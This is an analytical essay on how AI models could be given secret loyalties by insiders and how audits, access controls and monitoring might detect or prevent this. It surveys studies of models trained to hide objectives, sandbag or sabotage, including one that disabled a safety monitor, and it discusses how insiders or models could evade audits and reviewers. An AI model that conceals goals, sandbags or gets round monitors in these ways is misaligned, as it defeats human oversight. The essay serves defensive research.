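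A loyalty passed from each model to its successor lasts only if every handover succeeds. If each one succeeded 90% of the time, the loyalty would have a 59% chance of surviving five generations and a 35% chance of surviving ten. At 50%, its chance of surviving five would be about 3%. Errors might also accumulate, with a model's idea of what its principal wants shifting slightly at each handover, just as the less carefully trained Qwen model extended its loyalty to similar politicians. However, a loyal model that is still running could check its successor and repair the loyalty, and each generation should be more skilled than the last.

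No experiment has shown the whole process. Researchers have found that a model can pass on traits such as a taste or an attitude through training data that looks innocuous, but these are much simpler than a plan to serve someone for years.

### How much AI research AI now does

Both arguments depend on how close AI is to building its own successors. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers were still in charge, and AI mainly assisted them, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

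Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The chain that Davidson and his co-authors describe, in which no human is involved after the first order, is not possible at Anthropic today because people still make the main decisions about each new model. A loyal model would have to get its changes past them. An attacker who wants the fully automated version therefore has a reason to wait.

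The wait may be short, though, because METR thinks development could speed up further by default, according to McCandlish. A model might also be able to pass on a loyalty without meeting METR's standard. Even if it cannot invent a better training method, it could still write or select some of the examples its successor learns from, and models at Anthropic already do a good deal of such supporting work. Partial inheritance, where a loyal model influences its successor while people make the big decisions, therefore seems possible in principle well before full automation. It is unknown whether any current model could do this reliably and without detection.

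The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If successors keep arriving at that rate, five generations would take well under a year. An attacker working by hand would have to plant the loyalty again every month or two, which would be a serious burden. A loyalty that each model passed on to its successor could spread through several generations before anybody had properly studied the first.

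These conclusions rest on evidence from one company, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. But the redactions also leave the public unable to tell which training tasks AI already handles without close supervision, and that matters more for inheritance than overall speed does.

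### Who is likeliest to try

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system. States have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging important technology, such as with the Triton malware, which targeted industrial safety equipment. The main deterrent is the diplomatic fallout if they are caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders next, as "moderately likely", because they have access and knowledge but face prison. They give terrorist groups the same rating but expect them to succeed less often. They largely dismiss criminals, because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better.

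In his later essay, Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. *AI-enabled coups* puts leaders within AI projects first, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Banerjee and Aarne rank everyone who might sabotage or subvert an AI system, including by crude poisoning of public data, while the other two works are about who might plant a loyalty that could win its principal lasting power. A foreign state has many uses for a backdoor in a coding agent, but few people are as well placed as a chief executive to make every future model loyal to themselves.

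The same difference appears with terrorists. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* considers it unlikely that an extremist would plant an ideology in a model, since very few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and have the access to subvert a company's training. Many more people with that access are self-interested. This reasoning is convincing for sophisticated attacks, and it is consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's higher rating, which covers rudimentary ones.

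None of these rankings includes a probability or rests on a known case of a planted loyalty. For executives, Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen is the nearest parallel because its cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. The case shows that a large company can ship a product with hidden behaviour for years, but the motive was profit, and fraud for profit is much more common than an attempt to seize a government.

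The categories also overlap, because states recruit insiders. Banerjee expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. If so, ranking states above insiders describes who gives the orders, even though an insider still has the access.

If the best time to plant a loyalty is still to come, it also matters who will have access then. An engineer with a grudge may have lost the necessary access by the time a model can pass a loyalty on, because AI will be doing the engineer's job. A state whose recruit loses access can recruit somebody else. Executives will be among the last people AI replaces, and they can decide when it replaces everyone below them.

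## What audits can and cannot find in a model

A company can check whether somebody has tampered with its model by questioning the model, inspecting its internal workings, or searching its training data. Researchers have tried all three methods on models in which colleagues had planted something for them to find. The results are mixed, and nobody running these audits wanted them to fail.

### Three ways to examine a model

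Questioning a model is a black-box audit, which requires only sending messages and reading the replies. The auditor can ask about hidden aims, invent situations that might tempt a disloyal model, or have an AI agent hold thousands of conversations with it. Damning behavior is strong evidence, but good behavior shows only how the model acts in the situations tested. A narrow secret loyalty has already escaped audits based on outputs alone, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

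A white-box audit requires the model's weights and software that records its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular state, such as deception, from the activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to tell when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave. The probes scored over 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that methods like this mainly reveal what information is present in a network, and leave open whether the model uses it. Finding detailed information about a government in a model therefore doesn't show that the model is loyal to that government.

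Detectors also tend to find only what their builders had in mind. Those made for specific failures all presuppose the behaviour they target, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on one type of lie told by four language models. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of that type and 0.67 on types they had not seen.

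An auditor who searches the training data needs a complete copy and, ideally, records of where each item came from. A search can show which data might have taught the model a behaviour, and perhaps who added that data, without relying on the model's outputs. It cannot find data that nobody recorded. Harmful training data can also pass screening, so an auditor may read the relevant files and see nothing wrong.

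### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test of these methods is the blind audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective it would not disclose, then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

The hidden objective was to exploit, wherever possible, the biases of reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges by grading a model's answers during post-training. Real reward models have such biases and give high marks for things people do not particularly want. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025), which describes a later rebuild of the model, training began with invented documents describing 52 biases. Further training made the model act on them and conceal that it was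 doing so. The resulting habits looked unrelated. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, recommended films at the end of answers about other subjects, and gave countries' populations in brackets. To succeed, a team had to work out what the habits had in common, since noticing only the chocolate would not have revealed the objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model through its ordinary interface, while the others had its weights and training data. This suggests that the extra access helped, but one failure is weak evidence. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it is also unclear which mattered more.

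Human auditors cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The key tools were a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may overstate their ability.

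Marks and colleagues also questioned the original model in unusual ways. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about the biases. When it continued a passage that discussed the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model after its final training in concealment, so a method that works on one model may be useless on another with the same secret.

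### What AuditBench measured

One model with one secret is a narrow basis for conclusions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two training methods for planting them, and two kinds of training against confessing (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). The behaviours include constant flattery, inventing citations, and a secret loyalty in the form of a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

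The auditor is an AI agent that can chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and gets an extra tool in 12 of them. After its investigation, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times for every model and set-up.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine activations did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest cut success to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

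The model's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An insider would presumably choose the kind of training used for the hardest group.

These results seem to conflict with those of Marks and colleagues, in whose game teams with deeper access did better. But none of AuditBench's tools searches the training data, and such searches were important to success in the earlier game. The agent also often failed to use the good evidence it had. In one case an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was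 far from the strongest model available by late 2026, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

In other respects the benchmark is easier than a real audit. The agent gets ten guesses, and every model has something planted in it. An agent that always reports ten suspicions would report ten false ones about a model with nothing planted in it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of a model to have known quirks, then trained a small add-on that makes any of those versions describe its own quirk. With the add-on attached to AuditBench's models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. Although the add-on is used to question a model, the auditor needs the model's weights to attach it.

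The add-on brought out 16 of the 52 biases in the rebuilt model from the 2025 game, compared with 2 without it. The objective behind them never appeared in the model's answers. If a secretly loyal model responded in the same way, the auditor might get a list of odd favours without learning whom they were for. The add-on was also much less effective when the behaviour was already present in the model from which the add-on was built. In a test of two behaviours, the share of answers that reported them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. The add-on may therefore be less likely to reveal a loyalty that an insider had already planted in that starting model.

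### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

An auditor in a real company does not know whether there is anything to find. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for instance by failing a test on purpose. In the study, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by questioning the models and probing their activations.

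The auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right, one fewer than if they had declared every model innocent.

A test at Anthropic a month later went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with the same settings used for a real release. A researcher who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study these, and classified all five models correctly.

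The main difference is that these models carried out their sabotage openly. They deleted files, and one disabled a safety monitor it had been asked to repair. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models to fool auditors, as they think a malicious developer would. A model that an insider had carefully prepared would probably be more like theirs, although sandbagging is different from loyalty, and one audit team's poor results may not be typical.

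The human was necessary even with overt saboteurs. The automated auditor's summary and scores identified only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. Averaging could also hide a loyalty that rarely shows in a model's behavior.

### Changing only the name

Unlike most hidden behaviours, a secret loyalty favours somebody in particular. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes this as a starting point for defenders. An auditor can keep a situation fixed, change only the possible principal, and look for special treatment.

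Suppose a model summarises bids for a government contract. An auditor writes a bid that mentions an unexplained payment to a consultant and names a real person as the bidder's owner. The auditor has the model summarise the bid many times, then repeats the test with other owners' names, changing nothing else. If the model leaves out the payment in 30% of summaries for almost every owner but in 70% for one of them, the auditor has found that the model gives that owner special treatment.

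An auditor can test a model for loyalty without a confession, and without knowing in advance what a loyal model would do, as long as the test gives the model a chance to act on that loyalty. The bonus experiment by So and Imas used the same logic. It also shows a limit of the method, which can reveal favouritism but not whether anyone planted it.

Some special treatment of individuals is legitimate. A model should treat a bidder convicted of fraud with more caution, and it has more information about famous people than obscure ones. The auditor should therefore compare presidents with presidents and chief executives with chief executives, and include situations where a person's record is irrelevant. If the company allows access to the model's activations, the auditor could also check whether one name affects the model's internal decision-making in a way that similar names do not, though it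 would still be difficult to separate loyalty from ordinary knowledge.

### What the comparison costs

Take 100 possible principals and 50 situations. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor runs each combination 20 times:

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

At an assumed 10 cents each, 100,000 conversations would cost $10,000, a small sum for an AI company. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Another AI model would have to do most of the grading, and the auditor would need some reason to trust it.

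The 100,000 conversations form 5,000 groups of 20, one for each pairing of a principal with a situation. Suppose the model normally favours a person in 30% of conversations, but it is loyal to one principal and acts on this in only one of the 50 situations, where it favours that principal 70% of the time. That principal's average over all 50 situations is 30.8%. With 1,000 conversations per principal, chance alone moves an average by more than this 0.8-point difference, so the auditor has to look at the groups separately.

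In an ordinary group, the model should show favour in about 6 of 20 conversations, and in the loyal group in about 14. If the auditor flags every group where it shows favour 12 or more times, there is an 89% chance that the loyal group will be flagged. About 26 ordinary groups will also be flagged by chance, because there are so many groups. The auditor can then run 200 new conversations for each flagged group, which is enough to easily tell a 30% rate from a 70% rate. This adds a little over 5,000 conversations, or about 5% to the total.

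A shortlist makes the test much smaller. The auditor might choose five suspects, such as the executives and states best placed to plant a loyalty, and five similar names for comparison. Testing these ten principals in the same 50 situations takes 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the original number.

It may be wiser to use the saved conversations to test more situations. With the original 100,000 conversations, the auditor could now test 500 situations. If the loyalty appears in only one of 1,000 situations the auditor might have thought of, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, and a random sample of 500 has a 50% chance.

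A shortlist misses anybody who is not on it. An attacker could make the model loyal to a relative, a little-known company or an office. If the loyalty stays dormant until the model sees a password, even the full 100,000 conversations will probably show nothing, even if the beneficiary is on the list. The model might also recognise a test if the auditor lets it see more than one copy of the same bid at a time, with different names. Even a single artificial conversation can look like a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two projects from early 2026 that try to make audit conversations harder to distinguish from real use.

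### When a suspect helps to run the audit

In all of these experiments, the auditors could rely on the organisers to give them the right model, the right data and an honest account of the rules. If an insider is involved, auditors may not be able to rely on any of these.

An insider might know the tests. In the saboteur experiment, Anthropic's automated auditor started from about 700 written instructions, and employees who maintain such a list know which situations it covers. As with the planted samples that test a data filter, the defence is to have somebody else write new instructions in secret, in this case after the company has fixed the final weights. The shortlist of possible principals needs the same protection, because an attacker who sees it learns which names the auditor will not try. Circulating the shortlist within the company is also awkward if the chief executive is on it.

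An insider might give auditors a copy of the training data with a few files missing. Searching the training data was so useful in the 2025 game that this could deprive auditors of one of their best tools. Auditors would do better to take the data directly from protected storage than to accept it from the team that assembled it.

An insider might give auditors the wrong model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related deception with 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. The developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made or how much computing power they used. Detection improved only as the auditor saw more of the classifier's internals. Classifiers are much simpler than language models, but an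 auditor who queries a language model through a connection the suspect controls has a similar problem. Before the audit, someone independent should check that the weights under examination match those in use.

A senior insider's easiest way to hide a planted loyalty may be to choose the auditors. An executive can pick a friendly firm, give it a narrow question, or assign the audit to employees who depend on the executive for promotion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers often see only a model's outputs. The people best able to find a planted loyalty therefore often work with the person who planted it.

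### What an outside auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; conversations with several versions of the model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
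| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| 3 | Several years; full access to internals and training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; several independently selected teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

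When they wrote in January 2026, only the first level of audit was achievable. They expected the second by the middle of the year and thought the other two might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. The audits that companies could already buy therefore took the company's statements largely at face value, which makes them poorly suited to finding a secret loyalty, since that is by definition concealed on purpose.

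The scale treats the company as a single party that is either honest or not, but an honest company may unknowingly hand over false records that one engineer prepared. Even a second-level audit, which assumes that the samples are representative, could then go wrong without anybody in management lying. If the suspects are a few engineers, an auditor may not need the highest level, because it could be enough to get the weights, data and logs from people outside that group, with management's help. If the suspects include the chief executive, the auditor can place little trust in that help and needs something closer to the fourth level.

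An auditor looking for a planted loyalty would need a copy of the deployed weights with independent proof that it is the right one, the training data and its history, and earlier saved versions of the model for comparison. The auditor would also need permission to run tests that nobody at the company has seen, and enough computing power to run them. Few outside investigations have had close to this much access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved. Such an inquiry might establish how a break-in happened, but it could not test whether the model behaves differently for different principals, because that requires querying the model.

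Auditors' independence depends partly on money. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. From the third level up, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. Findings about an insider also have to go to someone that insider can't overrule, so the head of security can receive a report on an engineer but not one on their own conduct.

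Companies can reasonably object that every outsider with full access to the weights is another person who could steal them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that deeper access may raise security concerns. Having auditors work on the company's premises, with permission to read but not copy or change anything, would reduce the risk.

Auditors may also need less than full access. When Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection in language models, almost all the benefit of internal access came from a single layer, the one closest to the output. On average, a probe trained on 100 conversations with access to that layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 conversations with no internal access. A company could perhaps reveal one layer and keep the rest private. However, these results are for lies similar to those in the training examples. On one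 unfamiliar kind of lie, more access made the probes slightly worse, and an auditor looking for a planted loyalty cannot expect it to resemble the training examples.

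## Applying access limits, monitoring and red-team tests to staff

An audit may reveal tampering after it has happened. To prevent tampering, or at least catch it early, a company can limit what each staff member can do and monitor the systems they use. Most of these safeguards and the ways around them are decades old.

### How the safeguards work and what defeats them

Under the rule of least access, people get only the permissions that their current work requires. Someone who writes prompts for a model does not need permission to change its weights, and a researcher who needs that permission in March may not need it in June. The rule usually fails through privilege creep, in which people keep old permissions because nobody withdraws them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report based on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, the research organisation RAND proposes that nobody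 have permanent access to the most sensitive systems and that people have to renew their permissions from time to time.

A company could also narrow access by having researchers who need to experiment on the weights send their code to a secure server that limits how much output it returns. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 1,000 months to steal a 1-terabyte model. A tenth of the file might be enough for a thief, but copying that much would still take one person more than eight years, or ten people working together ten months. But the quota limits only what leaves the server. It doesn't stop an insider from planting a backdoor by adding poisoned documents, and a few hundred of these take up far less space than the model.

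Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the engineer who rewrites a monitor does not decide whether the new version is deployed, and the administrator who runs a server cannot edit its login records. This may be impossible in a team of three, whose members have to cover for one another during holidays and emergencies. In a larger team, one person can still end up controlling a whole task through privilege creep, the gradual accumulation of access rights.

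Multi-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a particular action. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to use it for changes to training datasets and data filters, and for deploying new models. Its weak point is that the second person may not pay attention. If one colleague in 20 approves changes without reading them, an insider who can choose the approver will choose that colleague. If software assigns approvers at random, the insider has only a 5% chance of getting a careless one. Some systems also have an emergency command that skips approval, or let people edit the underlying files directly. RAND considers it critical to close such routes. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can also propose a change from one and approve it from the other. A compulsory delay helps because it gives the real employees time to notice.

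A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has altered an old entry. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If someone outside the team keeps a copy of the latest hash, even the log's administrator cannot secretly rewrite old entries. The administrator might still be able to stop the log from recording. A single wrong setting prevented logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A log is also useful only if somebody reads it soon enough to act.

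Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from privileged access. Martin and Mercer warn that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them, and checks at hiring miss anyone who turns hostile later. Vetting also does little to stop recruiters from lying about who they are. In an example from RAND, a foreign agent approaches an employee who believes AI progress should be slower, pretends to share that belief, and invents a plan that seems to serve it. An employee deceived in this way might sincerely pass any test of loyalty. The experts RAND consulted estimated a 60 to 80% chance that a leading criminal hacking group could win the cooperation of an insider at a typical target, and a chance of more than 80% for the most capable states. These figures are rough averages of opinion, but they are a strong reason not to rely on good character alone.

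Colleagues may notice what vetting missed. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure may be lower for insiders in general, since careful ones are less likely to be convicted. Staff will not use a reporting channel if they see reporting as informing on a friend, or if the report might reach the person it is about. RAND therefore wants employees to know whom they can contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

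### What RAND asks for at each security level

RAND sorts its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop a more capable attacker than the last. A company at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions that restrain insiders |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Permissions according to broad job roles; a log of which account opened the weights, and when |
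| SL2 | Frequent removal of permissions that people no longer need; a log that staff can add to but not edit |
| SL3 | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; access that expires; background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access; a red team with an employee's credentials |
| SL4 | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights; hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs; monitoring systems that most staff cannot see; occasional integrity tests; screening like that for people who work with nuclear weapons |
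| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone; no spare keys or other way back in |

RAND does not count insiders as attackers until SL3, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 with few defences against its own staff.

SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

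At SL3, RAND calls for sufficiently capable models to have no separate connection that lets users avoid the normal limits and monitoring. This less prominent rule may matter more for the misuse of internal models, because a company that followed it strictly could not let an employee use a powerful helpful-only model unobserved.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of weights, and says that protecting a model's integrity is outside its scope. Some of the measures can still help protect integrity. A second approver can stop a poisoned dataset as well as an illicit copy, and so can a 24-hour delay if the company applies it to training data. Other measures, like the quota on output, do little to prevent tampering. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still let one engineer change the training data without anybody else's approval.

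The higher levels are also expensive. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, its experts argued most about those that would harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but that some kinds of test have deterred it.

Access limits cannot remove what insiders already know. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, propose five levels for protecting the techniques behind AI progress, parallel to those for weights. In both sets, programmes against insider threats begin at the third level, which they think a company can probably reach while still looking like an ordinary company. At the fourth and fifth levels, staff would face vetting to government standards and limits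 on travel and communication. Knowledge of a company's defences is also hard to contain, because an engineer who loses access to the monitoring code will still remember how the monitor works.

### What companies say they have adopted

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies on the risks of their most advanced models. Outsiders usually can't check how closely staff follow these commitments.

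The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy requires security against insider threats, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also recommends that the whole industry extend this protection to cover everyone up to and including the chief executive, and it refers to RAND's SL4.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal called "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, it did not report meeting this goal. It has set a deadline of July 2027 for a broader programme to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training.

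Isolated networks, which RAND requires at its highest security level, have been harder to plan. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that they would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work. It had given less attention to the accompanying physical security, but it had started using some of the necessary controls in its real systems and planned to run some models in isolation soon.

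The roadmap also shows how differently companies can treat outsiders and staff. Anthropic cut some passages from the public version, partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full text. A hostile insider among them could therefore read the details withheld from outside attackers. RAND's SL4 would restrict such details to fewer people. However, employees who have read the full plan can object if the company fails to carry it out, which is a safeguard against managers abandoning it.

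### Having AI review what staff do

Buck Shlegeris, who helped found the field of AI control, has asked how its techniques might work on people. In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, he argues that cheap and capable AI would let companies take precautions that need too much labour when people do all the checking, and he describes four of them.

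The most direct approach is to review every command an engineer types. Before a command runs, software shows it to an AI, along with what the engineer has been doing. The AI blocks any command it finds very suspicious and alerts a colleague. It lets a slightly suspicious command run but quietly marks it for later review. This resembles multi-party authorisation, except that the second party reviews every action and doesn't tire.

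Shlegeris calls his second idea "trust displacement". When a job requires access that a hostile employee could abuse, the company gives the job to an AI and takes the access away from people. An administrator who wants to change a server would describe the change in plain English, and the AI would write and run the commands. An attack is harder to hide in an English request than in a line of code. An AI could also sort through confidential files and pass on only what a researcher needs, so that fewer people have to open the files.

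AI could also write detailed permissions. Tools that specify exactly which files a program may touch already exist, but people outside the military seldom use them because they are tedious to set up. Finally, AI could investigate alerts from security software, which often go unexamined because nobody has the time.

An insider might try to trick the AI reviewer into approving something harmful. Shlegeris argues that insiders can't easily practise on the real system. A trick that would work on the hundredth attempt is no threat if the company catches and dismisses the insider after the first. Insiders can still practise at home on publicly available models, but the company can make this less useful by hiding any text the suspect wrote from the investigating AI, since a trick would have to be in that text.

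Shlegeris is very unsure whether these measures would radically reduce overall security risk, but he is more confident that they could make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data. When he wrote, AI companies were not planning such measures. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is now close to the monitoring he proposed, at least if the company reviews its records promptly.

### False alarms

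An accurate monitor can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Each month, the monitor flags 90% of the malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

Malicious staff flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

Honest staff flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 = about 50

Only about one flagged person in 12 is malicious, because honest staff outnumber malicious staff by roughly a thousand to one. With one malicious employee instead of five, it would be about one in 57. If the false flags fell at random each month, around 570 honest people, more than a tenth of the staff, would be flagged at least once over a year.

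A flag can justify investigating someone, but it is much too weak to justify firing them. Suppose investigators use separate evidence to examine everyone the monitor flags in a month. They clear 95% of the honest people, but they also mistakenly clear 20% of the malicious ones. On average, about 3.6 malicious and 2.5 honest people remain under suspicion. Most of the suspects are then guilty, but the company has missed 1.4 of its 5 malicious insiders, where the monitor alone would have missed 0.5. The company has to decide which mistake is worse, and catching an insider who might corrupt a future model could justify interviewing many honest employees.

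False alarms are a bigger problem for a system that checks every command. If 5,000 people each run 200 commands a day, the system checks a million. Wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, investigating these would take more than 200 people working full time. At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least 5% of the workforce, which would be 250 people in this company, so false alarms would occupy most of the team. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about two people could handle them. Shlegeris would have AI investigate most alarms first, which solves the labour problem but makes the company rely even more on AI.

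### Privacy, dissent and compromised reviewers

OpenAI may already use some of this monitoring to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account from The Information, which relied on one anonymous source. When a news story reveals internal information about OpenAI, the company's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then suggests possible sources of the leak by finding files or channels that contain the information and listing who had access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

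Staff may reasonably object to having an AI read their messages, which will include complaints about managers and news about their health. Monitoring might also damage trust, and Martin and Mercer point out that a high level of trust benefits an organisation in many ways besides reducing insider risk. Grievances are one cause of insider threats, so a company that treats everyone as a suspect might create some of the hostility it is trying to detect.

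The effect on dissent worries me-too critics of surveillance in any workplace, but it has a particular importance here.

A whistleblower who gathers evidence of a leader's misconduct can look much like a spy. Both open files outside their usual work, copy them and contact outsiders. If employees know that an AI monitors for this pattern, some will not report misconduct. Monitoring might then reduce the risk from engineers but increase the risk from executives, who have less fear of being exposed.

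One compromise is to monitor systems instead of conversations. To tamper with a model, an insider has to access the weights, the training data, the monitors or the code around them, and a company can record all of that without reading anyone's email. These records would not reveal a plot while people were only discussing it, but they would show the tampering. The company could also exempt its reporting channels from monitoring and require approval from somebody outside management before anyone searches private messages. Monitoring systems can also deter insiders without anyone reading their messages. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors what they do with the weights, because knowing this deters some of them.

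The AI reviewer may be compromised. Shlegeris sets this problem aside by assuming that the models are not trying to undermine the security measures. If a company worries that its models are scheming, he suggests other precautions, mainly sting operations, which give a model a fake opportunity to misbehave. But a reviewer with a secret loyalty might pass every sting that does not involve the person or group it is loyal to.

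Suppose an AI reviewer normally catches 90% of hostile actions, and there is a 2% chance that somebody has trained it to ignore one particular group. That group's average chance of getting caught falls only from 90% to 88.2% (0.98 × 0.9), but the average understates the danger, because a group that knows it has corrupted the reviewer can act without any risk of the reviewer catching it. Human reviewers can be corrupt too, but a conspirator would have to win them over one at a time, while a single altered model might review the entire staff.

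Trust displacement makes failures even more serious, because the AI then holds the access that people have given up. An insider may be able to misuse an emergency override that lets people take over from the AI, but without one, nobody can easily overrule an AI that has gone wrong. It is probably better to keep the override but require two people to activate it, and to use an AI reviewer from a different source than the models whose developers it monitors.

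### Testing the safeguards with a red team

Researchers test AI control by having a red team act as a hostile model. A company could test its safeguards against insider misuse in much the same way, by having testers act as hostile employees.

The testers would get the same access as people in a particular job, including old permissions that those people tend to keep. They would attempt a harmless change that somebody ought to notice. For example, a tester with a data engineer's permissions might add 50 ordinary documents to a training dataset without the required approval. Each document would carry a mark that only the organiser of the test could recognise, so the company could find and remove them all afterwards.

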